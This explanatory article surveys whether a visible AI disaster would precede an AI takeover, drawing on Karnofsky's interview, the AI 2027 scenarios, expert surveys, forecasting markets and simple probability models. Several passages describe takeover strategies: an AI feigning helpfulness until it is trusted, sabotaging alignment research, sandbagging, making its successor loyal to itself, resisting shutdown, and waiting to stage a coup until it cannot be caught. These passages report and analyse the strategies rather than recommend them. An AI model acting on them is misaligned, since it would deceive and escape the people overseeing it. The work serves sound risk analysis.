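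Later in the interview, Karnofsky imagined what he would do if he were an AI that wanted power but was not yet much more capable than people. His starting point was to "do absolutely nothing". The AI would be as helpful and honest as possible and harm nobody. People would come to trust it, put it in charge of more and more, and make it more capable, until it was writing everyone's code and "things are over before they start". He thought this would put people who worry about alignment in an almost impossible position because, with no bad behaviour to point to, they would be unlikely to have convincing evidence.

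He called this an ideal. He agreed with Wiblin that the AI would face a deadline because a newer model might replace it, a pressure Hubinger had also considered. The AI might respond by quietly interfering with the training of later models to make them more loyal to it. It would also have a reason to sabotage alignment researchers who were close to exposing it. He thought AI systems at different companies might struggle to coordinate, and that many would sometimes be irrational and "might make mayhem" even when doing so was stupid.

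Most of the visible failures would come from those exceptions. An AI that planned well would avoid obvious disasters, and Karnofsky thought releasing a biological weapon would be one of its worst options. It probably wouldn't give the AI control of the world, and it would make people extremely angry and extremely aware of the problem. They might shut the AI down, or just use it less and monitor it more closely. So a disaster on that scale would more likely come from a person or from an AI that had badly miscalculated.

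Even misbehaviour that people see might not alarm them. Karnofsky suggested that an AI could befriend many people and tell them that it was being treated unfairly, with no privacy or property. If it then caused trouble, it could present this as a protest, and its friends would defend it. People would know that an AI was responsible but disagree about whether it was a warning.

Elsewhere in the interview, Karnofsky gave more reason to expect early evidence. He recalled an old chart, used by Bostrom and others, that placed a "village idiot" and Einstein almost next to each other on a scale of intelligence, implying that AI would pass from one to the other almost instantly. He considered the chart falsified. He thought AI had passed the lower point around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, so researchers had already had two and a half years to study systems capable enough to be interesting but not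 capable enough to hide everything.

Researchers had found plenty of AI systems that cheated at coding tasks. But Karnofsky said nobody had seen a model operating freely in some environment try to set up a copy of itself that couldn't be shut down, or move money into its own account. He thought the models of the time were too unreliable to be hiding such attempts. He said this a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't be taken as his current view of the evidence.

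Karnofsky gave no probability for an AI Chernobyl when he raised the idea. The 80,000 Hours summary highlights his roughly 50/50 odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. A future that goes well might still include a disaster. He said he expected people to misuse AI and cause some harm, and he gave COVID-19 as an example of a problem that people handled badly but that vaccines made much less deadly. A future that goes badly could also include a disaster or not, so the 50% can't be converted into the chance of a warning.

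### *AI 2027* and its two endings

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and described it as their best guess about the effects of superhuman AI. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, until they reached one, then discarded the draft and started over. This resembles the method in the 20-disaster example, in which choosing the most plausible next event each time could leave out disasters that are likely as a group.

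The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up its research. It comes close to disaster twice in 2027. First, China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2, meaning the numbers that make up the trained system. Then OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, and outside evaluators show that a modified version can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of it would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model resists attempts to trick it, and its weights stay on OpenBrain's servers. If terrorists had obtained the model, the story could easily have included a visible disaster.

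By September 2027, OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is sabotaging research that might expose them. Researchers notice that some copies do better on alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do badly. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The researchers describe this inconclusive evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October.

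This leak alerts the public. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Nobody has been hurt, so the leak isn't a visible disaster, and it wouldn't meet Hubinger's definition of a warning shot. But it might meet Kokotajlo's first definition from 2020, and it would fit Lifland's loose standard of anything that frightens the public. The 75% estimate for a warning shot, which is probably Lifland's, is therefore compatible with a story he co-wrote that has no visible disaster.

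A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the two endings diverge.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 has only become more careful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. This removes the deadline Karnofsky and Wiblin discussed, because Agent-4 no longer faces replacement by an AI with different goals.

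In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but it decides to wait because people might still manage to shut it down. It would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, compared with what it hopes to gain, and it could lose everything if an attempt failed. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

The lack of disasters then makes people less cautious. They remember warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons, disinformation and stock market crashes, and because "these never materialized" they ignore newer warnings. By 2028 people joke about AI safety researchers. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal that is really an agreement between themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor releases a dozen biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

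The people in this story get a warning, but how early it comes depends on what counts as the catastrophe. The killing starts more than two and a half years after the leak. But according to the scenario, December 2027, only two months after the leak, was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then questions several copies separately. They contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds more transparent models and eventually a superintelligence that obeys the committee. No disaster comes before the shutdown, and people survive because the company takes its internal investigation seriously.

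The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so it doesn't indicate which is more likely. The authors describe the likelihoods in words. They based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to keep control from the same starting point.

| Scenario | Visible disaster before takeover | Cause of the alarm | Time between alarm and takeover | What the authors say about likelihood |
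|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2023 | A huge bank theft; possibly the seizure of a small country | AI systems stealing money and manipulating people | No dates, but too short for people to act | His default picture if people pay little attention; no probability |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | None | Leaked memo about a deceptive AI | About two months until people lose control; over two and a half years until the killing | What seemed most plausible |
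| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None before the company shuts down Agent-4 | The same memo | No AI takeover | The most likely way for people to keep control from that point |

Even the memo might never have appeared. In a note, the authors call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, which was already somewhat better than people at AI research. They didn't know how hard the leading company would look, or how much an AI would have to misbehave to pass its goals to its successor. If nobody had caught it, the race ending might have followed with no alarm.

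Another note discusses a more visible failure, in which the AI escapes from its data centre. The authors thought this possible but not the most likely course, because people would eventually notice and the AI had more to gain by staying. They listed reasons they could be wrong. For example, an AI might find it hard to align its successor, or might not fear being caught if its developers were too rushed to respond properly.

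Public failures are also scarce because of where the authors expect AI to be used first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expected companies to automate AI research before other work, so most people would still be doing their jobs in much the same way when AI became superintelligent. Christiano's examples of AI employees embezzling and AI soldiers deserting require an economy and an army that already rely on AI. If the most dangerous systems develop inside a few companies, there is much less opportunity for a public failure.

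In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in about a year, though the authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or quickly. If it took five years, there would be much more time for things to go wrong in public. The story has nothing in 2026 like the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that its authors underestimated how soon fairly weak AI agents would do something alarming.

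### Later scenarios from the same team

In 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on the slowdown ending. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, which the authors thought was closer to the state of the industry at the start of that year. It also changes how Agent-4 reacts when people discover that it is misaligned. In the original, the company shuts it down, but the authors now thought it plausible that so capable an AI would not "go down without a fight".

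An AI that resists shutdown is much more likely to do visible damage than one that gives researchers inconsistent answers, so the original slowdown ending may make discovery look safer than its authors believe it would be. But the variation doesn't provide a new estimate, because they changed the number of rivals as well as the AI's behaviour, and called the new behaviour plausible without saying how likely it was.

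In 2026 the team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which instead describes what the team thinks should happen, according to an EA Forum post by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a deal that bans runaway improvement of AI by AI and that each can verify. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

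A scenario written as a recommendation is even weaker evidence about probability than one written as a prediction. Its authors could include a disaster to explain why governments act, or omit one to show that governments needn't wait for it, without changing their forecast. They don't seem to expect the plan to happen by default. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reports on what appears to be the same plan, quotes Larsen as saying that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo". He wanted the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

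## Estimates from expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms

Panels, surveys and forecasting websites ask many people the same question and collect percentages, whereas written scenarios usually include only a few words about likelihood. Most of the questions are only about whether AI will cause a disaster of a certain size, and very few are about how such a disaster would change the chance of extinction. The most detailed answers come from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin et al., August 2024).

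### How the *Conditional Trees* questions came about

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. By default, the interviewers asked for events that would raise the estimate.

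Some interviewees suggested that warning shots might occur, but they expected very different responses. One imagined a major AI disaster leading the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. Another imagined deceptive AI systems causing deaths or heavy losses while nobody had good ideas about what to do and politicians showed little interest.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions, then cut the list to 13, two of which came from a forecasting website. Eight superforecasters helped choose the 13 by answering questions in about a minute each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each one chosen. Eleven experts, who had less time, each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question had answers from only four to six experts.

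These experts were already worried about AI. On average, they gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 16.8%, against 0.25% for the superforecasters.

### What the warning-shot question asks

The study's best-known question, "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", came from an interviewee who imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, as a blacklist or watch list might. The question concerns ordinary people losing basic freedoms because of decisions AI systems make, though its name could suggest AI overthrowing a government.

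Any one of the following would count if it happened by 2030.

| What AI systems restrict | How many people it must affect | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to money | At least 1% of a country's population, or domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year |
| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election |
| Travel | More than 3% of a country's residents | Three months |
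| Internet access | More than 10% of a country's population | Three months |
| Housing or employment of a certain type or in a certain area | More than 5% of a country's citizens, by legal restriction | A year |

These are high thresholds. American laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting affect about 2.5% of the voting-age population, half the share the question requires. But the AI doesn't have to disobey anyone, so a government that used an obedient system to freeze its opponents' bank accounts could meet the conditions.

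The interviewee had also specified that the response would be inadequate, perhaps a clumsy workaround or security measures just for show. The question writers left out this condition, so the forecasters had to judge how people would respond.

### Extinction with and without the event

Five experts answered this question. On average, they gave the event a 37% chance and thought that, if it happened, the chance of extinction would be 1.9 times their original estimate. Multiplying the whole expert group's average estimate of about 17% by 1.9 gives a 32% chance of extinction if the event happens.

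| Event | Experts: chance of event | Experts: change in extinction risk if it happens | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: change in extinction risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 times | 16% | 13.4 times |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 66% | 1.1 times | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 54% | 1.4 times | 38% | 2.4 times |
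| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the global response is ineffective | Not asked | Not asked | 6% | 23.2 times |

Will Aldred, a reader of the summary that McCaslin and colleagues posted on the EA Forum, was surprised by a diagram that, as he understood it, made extinction more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it. On that reading, if the chance of extinction is 32% with the warning shot, it must be below 16% without it. A warning shot would be evidence of danger but might also prompt caution. Aldred thought it far from obvious which effect was larger and asked why the experts seemed so confident. He also noted that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at avoiding warning shots.

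The study's team replied that Aldred shouldn't read too much into any one number, because so few experts had answered each question. They added that the question covered only administrative disempowerment, which might be hard to recover from or might not provoke a reaction that reduces risk.

Their third point was that a different question had produced the opposite result. That question came from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. It described "escalating warning shots" that kill many people or do a great deal of damage. The worried participants, many of whom were also experts in *Conditional Trees*, gave a lower probability of catastrophe if those events happened, mostly for the reasons Aldred had given. The team couldn't tell whether the difference came from the wording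 or from the few people who happened to answer the disempowerment question.

Both results make sense if experts expect mass deaths to provoke a much stronger response than frozen bank accounts. The interview method may also have contributed, since it was mostly used to find events that would make people more worried. The study did not require the link between an event and extinction to be causal, so the 1.9 may reflect only what the event would reveal about the risk of extinction.

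The absence of a warning would also lower the experts' average estimate of extinction. If developers had not needed to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 times its original level, or roughly 10%. Someone who expected a dangerous AI to wait before acting would lower their estimate by less.

The study comes unusually close to answering whether a disaster would precede a catastrophe. The share of extinctions that would follow an event is the chance of the event multiplied by the factor by which it raises the risk of extinction. For administrative disempowerment, the experts' estimates give 0.37 × 1.9, or about 70%. The superforecasters' estimates give 0.16 × 13.4, or more than 200%, which is impossible.

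The impossible figure comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the chance of extinction 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers imply that if extinction happened, there would be a 50% chance that the event had come first. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and on average didn't change their estimate of extinction, which implies a figure of about 18%. The experts' 70% has a similar weakness. One of the five gave the event a 5% chance and thought it would triple the risk, which implies only 15%.

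Seven of the superforecasters later considered four events together: administrative disempowerment, the million deaths with an ineffective response, a power-seeking AI that developers try to disable, and experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap to make. By then, their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94% because two of them had changed their minds. They estimated that the risk would be about 10%, or 10.7 times as high, if all four events happened, and about 0.3% if none did.

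### The 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios

In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* answered it. They estimated how likely each of several paths to an existential catastrophe was, assuming that AI had caused one.

One path was a sudden takeover, in which a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two came from Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In the first, many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The last two paths were deliberate misuse and a war that AI developments made possible. Respondents could assign any remaining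 probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named paths was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The median respondent gave the three paths involving misaligned AI a combined 50%. But the researchers disagreed widely, and for each path at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

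The survey had no question about whether a smaller disaster would come first, and the answer can't be inferred from the paths. A sudden takeover leaves little time for a smaller disaster. A gradual loss of influence could include many visible failures, or be so slow that no single event alarms anyone. In a war, the first visible disaster could be the catastrophe itself.

If sudden takeovers make up 15% of catastrophes and never give a warning, and a visible disaster comes before 30% of the other catastrophes, then about 26% of all catastrophes would follow a visible disaster. If a visible disaster comes before 80% of the others, that share rises to 68%. The survey results are consistent with both. A group of influence-seeking AI systems might also wait until they could win, so sudden takeover isn't the only path that could come without warning.

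The surveyed researchers seem to have become less focused on sudden takeover. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate of its likelihood, although some may have come to expect another kind of catastrophe first.

### Forecasts that mention only a disaster

The most recent expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

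The experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

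The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the implied chance of a major disaster by 2031, which suggests that many of them expect governments to act without waiting for one.

A different panel was much more pessimistic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale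 intangible impacts". The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. This is above the other panel's implied 16% for all AI disasters by 2031, although that panel required only 50 deaths. Counting intangible harms may explain part of the gap, because such harms can be enormous without any single event that people would call a disaster.

Forecasting websites offer more questions but less reliable answers. Metaculus users submit probabilities, while Manifold users trade, mostly with play money, and the price is the forecast. The questions below include Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* and Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. They also include questions from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a round-up from early 2025, and Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*,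 on when AI will have killed a million people.

| Source and date | What counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | An AI malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 75% |
| *Probability of AI-caused disaster* (Metaculus), early 2025 | An AI malfunction that kills at least 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 25% |
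| Manifold, October 2025 | An AI's own actions cause $1 billion of losses, with each death counting as $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% |
| *Probability of AI-caused disaster* (Manifold), early 2025 | AI causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, including through misuse | Before 2030 | 32% |
| *Probability of AI-caused disaster* (Manifold), early 2025 | An AI disaster kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage | Before 2070 | 44% |
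| Manifold, February 2026 | AI acting in ways its operators could not reasonably predict kills at least a million people in total | 2050 | 36% (arithmetic) |

Both Metaculus questions exclude harm that a person ordered or caused by negligence, so the fall from 75% to 25% between them shows how much the severity threshold matters. Different thresholds probably also explain much of the gap between Manifold's 71% by 2030 and the expert panel's implied 16% by 2031. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count for Manifold but not for the panel.

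Some of the markets are too small to trust. About eight people had traded on the question about a million deaths. In early 2025, Manifold put the chance of AI killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 at 55%, and at least 10,000 at 56%, though the higher toll can't be more likely. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, on how much harm AI will do within three days by 2027, had about three traders in December 2025. They put the chance of more than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage at 15%, and the chance of the lowest band, below a tenth of those amounts, at 64%.

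### Forecasts that link a disaster to a later catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute put several of its *Conditional Trees* questions on both websites. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders estimate how likely AI is to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, depending on what happens beforehand. In May 2026, the market had about two traders, who gave these estimates.

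| Earlier event | Chance of extinction if it happens | Chance of extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

If an AI catastrophe happened before 2050, the market gave a 66% chance of extinction with an insufficient response and a 4% chance with a sufficient one. The overall chance of extinction after such a catastrophe, which would be the most useful figure here, is missing.

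Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance at 34% in December 2025, with about five traders. Together, the two markets imply a 17% chance of extinction, and a 69% chance that, if extinction occurred, administrative disempowerment would have come first. Both figures are almost identical to the experts', but this is hardly independent confirmation, since one trader who had read the study could have produced the match.

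Markets on extinction are also biased, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that this encourages people to bet against extinction. Metaculus doesn't use bets. In early 2025 its forecasters gave AI a 2% chance of reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100, far below the 17% that Manifold's two later markets imply.

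The expert panel's forecasts don't establish an order of events either. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. Any such catastrophe would also kill at least 50 people, so the 62% for a major disaster includes futures in which the catastrophe is the first disaster. Because the 62% is so much higher, the experts evidently expect most major AI disasters by 2050 to kill far fewer than 10% of people. Some wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before anything on that scale happened.

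Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years would kill 95% or more. The forecast fell from 50% in early 2025 to 30% in June 2026, when 329 people had taken part. By then, the forecasters thought it more likely than not that more than 5% of humanity would survive. The question doesn't cover whether the survivors would then face a second catastrophe.

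## How takeoff speed and the number of developers change the estimates

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It affects the chance of a visible disaster mainly through how long it lasts and how many organisations are running systems that could go wrong. People often use "fast takeoff" to mean one that is short, sudden and led by a single company, but these are separate properties, and the published estimates make different assumptions about each.

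### Fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoff

A takeoff is fast if it takes little calendar time, discontinuous if AI ability jumps much further than earlier trends would predict, and concentrated if one or very few developers have the leading systems.

A fast takeoff, a sudden jump in capability, and a single leading developer can each occur without the others. If AI systems did most AI research, takeoff might be fast but continuous, with ten years of ordinary progress fitting into one and each model only slightly better than the last. One training run might also produce a huge jump, after which progress might stall for years. A single developer could keep its lead throughout a slow takeoff.

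A fast, continuous takeoff passes only briefly through the stage at which AI can do a lot of damage but not take over. A discontinuous takeoff could skip that stage entirely. Concentrating development among fewer developers leaves fewer organisations in which a system could fail, but does not shorten or skip the stage.

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which GDP doubles over four years, or grows about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks speed has become an unhelpful way to discuss takeoff. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he calls Christiano's threshold arbitrary and sees no reason to treat futures that meet it as a separate group. He also thinks it is easy to bring in unstated assumptions, for example that people in a slow takeoff have woken up to the danger.

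Kokotajlo made that assumption explicit in 2020, when he wrote that the definition of a slow takeoff should include warning shots. Under that definition, the claim that "a slow takeoff will probably bring warning shots" is true whatever AI systems do. Christiano's definition avoids this circularity, but it is based on economic growth, which is the wrong measure here because an AI can attack a power grid without making anyone richer.

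| Estimate | Speed | Jumps in ability | Developers and their systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2020 | Relatively slow | Expected few | Expected varied motives; his 10–20% covers the case of uniform ones |
| Shah, 2020 | No condition | Excluded | No condition |
| Hubinger, 2020 | Any | Not needed | Any number, but with very similar systems |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Probably not slow | Thought them reasonably likely | Thought varied, widely distributed systems less likely |
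| Carlsmith, 2021 | No condition, only a 2070 deadline | No condition | No condition |
| Lifland, 2022 | Fairly fast | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bensinger, 2022 | Three months to five years between the first human-level AI and disaster | Not stated | One leader, with others catching up |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | About a year | None needed | One leading company |

Only Shah's estimate explicitly excludes a jump, so someone who thinks a jump is very likely could accept all his probabilities and still expect no warning.

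### A simple model of the window

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It covers the window from when AI systems become able to do serious harm until one of them becomes able to take over. For dangerous AI to cause a visible disaster before a takeover, the disaster has to happen in this window.

Suppose each developer's systems cause visible disasters at an average rate of *r* a year. In a very short time *t*, the chance that one developer has no disaster is about 1 − *rt*. Multiplying together all the short intervals in a window of *W* years gives *e*^(−*rW*). If there are *N* developers whose disasters are independent, the chance that all of them avoid one is *e*^(−*NrW*), so:

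P(at least one visible disaster) = 1 − *e*^(−*NrW*)

The table uses *r* = 0.2, or one disaster every five years for each developer.

| Developers | Two-month window | Six-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 15% | 39% | 86% |
| 10 | 28% | 63% | 98% |

The estimate depends only on the product of the length of the window, the number of developers, and how accident-prone each system is. Halving any one of these has the same effect, so two forecasters who disagree about the window can appear to disagree about how AI behaves.

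Lifland's 75% corresponds to a product of about 1.4, and Bensinger's 12% to one of about 0.13. A window of two years for Lifland and a little over two months for Bensinger would account for all of this elevenfold difference. But neither of them calculated this way, and Bensinger's requirement of hundreds of deaths also lowers the rate, so their views of the window may differ much less.

Doubling the number of developers from five to ten nearly doubles the chance of a visible disaster if the window is two months, but raises it only from 86% to 98% if the window is two years. The number of developers therefore changes the estimate much less if takeoff is slow.

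Uncertainty about the length of the window also lowers the estimated chance of a disaster. If a forecaster thinks two months and two years are equally likely, the chance with five developers is the average of 15% and 86%, or about 51%. Putting the average window of 13 months into the formula gives 66%, which is too high because each additional month adds less to the chance than the one before.

### Where the model fails

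The model's biggest weakness is that it treats disasters as random accidents. A system that chooses when to act might cause no trouble for the entire window and then take over. For that system *r* is zero, so a longer window or more developers would not make a visible disaster before the takeover more likely.

This objection applies only to the disasters that such a system would cause. Ordinary mistakes and misuse by people would continue. If half the rate of 0.2 came from systems that turned out to be patient, there would still be a 63% chance of a visible disaster among five developers over two years. But that disaster would be less informative, because it would come from a person or a clumsy system.

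The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, since more people will rely on AI as it improves. If *r* rose steadily from zero to 0.4 over two years, its average would still be 0.2 and the chance of a disaster would still be 86%, but three quarters of the expected disasters would fall in the second year.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes among its conditions for a successful warning shot that it come while there is still time for an effective preventive response. That time runs out before the model's window closes, because people need time to react. If governments need a year to act, only a disaster in the first year of the two-year window helps. With five developers, the chance of a disaster in that year is 63% at a constant rate and 39% at the rising rate. If the window is two months, the chance of a useful disaster is zero.

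A disaster can even prevent a response. The LessWrong post's example is a severe pandemic, which might leave governments with no capacity for anything else while AI development continued at much the same pace.

The model also leaves out reactions to smaller events. Caution after the first disaster can't change the chance of having at least one, but a run of harmless incidents beforehand might persuade developers to act differently. If they slowed down, the window would lengthen and the chance of a disaster would rise. If they fixed the worst faults, the rate would fall and so would the chance.

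A fast takeoff probably lowers the rate of visible disasters as well as shortening the window for them, because the most capable systems may spend much of that window inside a few companies, as Kokotajlo expected.

### Would similar systems fail together?

The formula assumes that developers' disasters are independent. Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* gives reasons to doubt this. He cited the cost of training and the temptation to copy a method that works. He also expected developers to use their first advanced AI to help build the next, which would probably pass on the first system's alignment, good or bad. More reckless organisations would eventually be able to train an equivalent of the first system, but he expected the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

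He stressed that homogeneity, the degree to which the leading AI systems share the same design, training and flaws, is independent of the other properties of takeoff. He thought it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and continuous and involve many organisations, but that they would all use AI systems with basically the same alignment. The first system would then matter as much as in a sudden takeoff, because developers couldn't count on correcting its flaws in later ones.

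Shah thought Hubinger was treating several kinds of similarity as one. He expected AI systems to share algorithms but not the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. He thought alignment depended significantly on fine-tuning, and pointed out that companies were already adapting GPT-3 to many different tasks. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only points it to a task. Whether the system is really trying to do that task or has some other objective would be settled before fine-tuning.

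Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about whether similar systems would cooperate. Shah observed that humans are very similar and still fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans are. He suggested they might share goals because they are exact copies, because an early misaligned system shaped its successors, because fine-tuning left existing goals in place, or because the same training process tends to produce the same goals each time.

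Shah thought humans are more uniform than AI systems. Evolution used vast resources to produce one design, which it copies with small changes, and people grow up in fairly similar environments. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had a completely different training environment from GPT-3. So someone who thinks human frauds come to light because humans vary can't assume that AI systems will lack that variety.

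One participant noted that rival fighter aircraft were very similar in each world war, mostly cloth-and-frame biplanes in the first and metal monoplanes in the second. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Japanese Zero differed in ways that mattered to pilots but were basically the same machine. Another replied that the Manhattan Project built two quite different bombs because nobody was sure which would work better. The answer also depends on the comparison, since vehicles in general are extremely varied. The aircraft comparison suggests that AI systems competing for the same job will be alike, but since aircraft have no goals, it is weak evidence about the goals of AI systems.

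Shah mainly objected that Hubinger's conclusion required a jump in ability as well as similarity among the systems. Even if every system had the same flaw, he argued, they would still go through a period when, as a group, they were bad at deceiving people. Hubinger replied that his conclusion required only that the systems be able to coordinate.

The model can show how much the estimate depends on coordination. Suppose the window is two years, and each developer has a 50% chance of building flawed systems, which cause 0.4 disasters a year, and a 50% chance of building sound ones, which cause none. The average rate is still 0.2 disasters a year.

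| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one visible disaster |
|---|---|
| Five developers, with flaws independent of one another | 80% |
| Five developers that share the same flaws or the same soundness | 49% |
| One developer | 28% |

If five developers' systems share flaws, the estimate for five moves only about 60% of the way towards the estimate for one. The 49% is an average of two cases: one in which the systems are sound and there is no disaster, and one in which five developers' flawed systems are in use and the chance of a disaster is 98%. Shah's estimates covered futures in which the problem was still unsolved, which resemble the flawed case, so shared flaws would hardly lower them.

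Having only one developer would not be enough to reach Hubinger's conclusion, because in the model one developer with two years still has a substantial chance of a visible disaster. Hubinger expected no warning shot from deceptive systems, which requires the systems to hold back together. In the model, their holding back lowers the rate of visible disasters, not the number of developers.

### The first attempt may be an overconfident one

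People who expect no warning usually have in mind a capable AI that accurately judges its chances of taking over. But if many AI systems want to take over, the first to try will probably be one that overrates its chances. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), is named after a player in an online game who charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. It imagines a thousand AI systems secretly planning to defeat humanity, each estimating how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of winning. The correct figure is ten years, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most of the systems would win if they waited as long as they planned to. But the first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years, from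 the system that most underestimates the time it needs.

The result depends on the number of separate estimates, because the first attack is late enough only if no system's estimate is below ten years. The chance of that is 1 in 8 with three systems and 1 in 1,024 with ten. A thousand copies that all made the same estimate would count as one system, and would be as likely to attack too late as too early. Hubinger's claim about similarity therefore also undermines this argument, while Shah's claim about varied fine-tuning supports it.

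titotal also tried releasing the systems over five years, with later ones stronger and better at judging their chances. The preparation needed fell from ten years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early. The weaker systems had a head start, and the good ones arrived too late to stop them.

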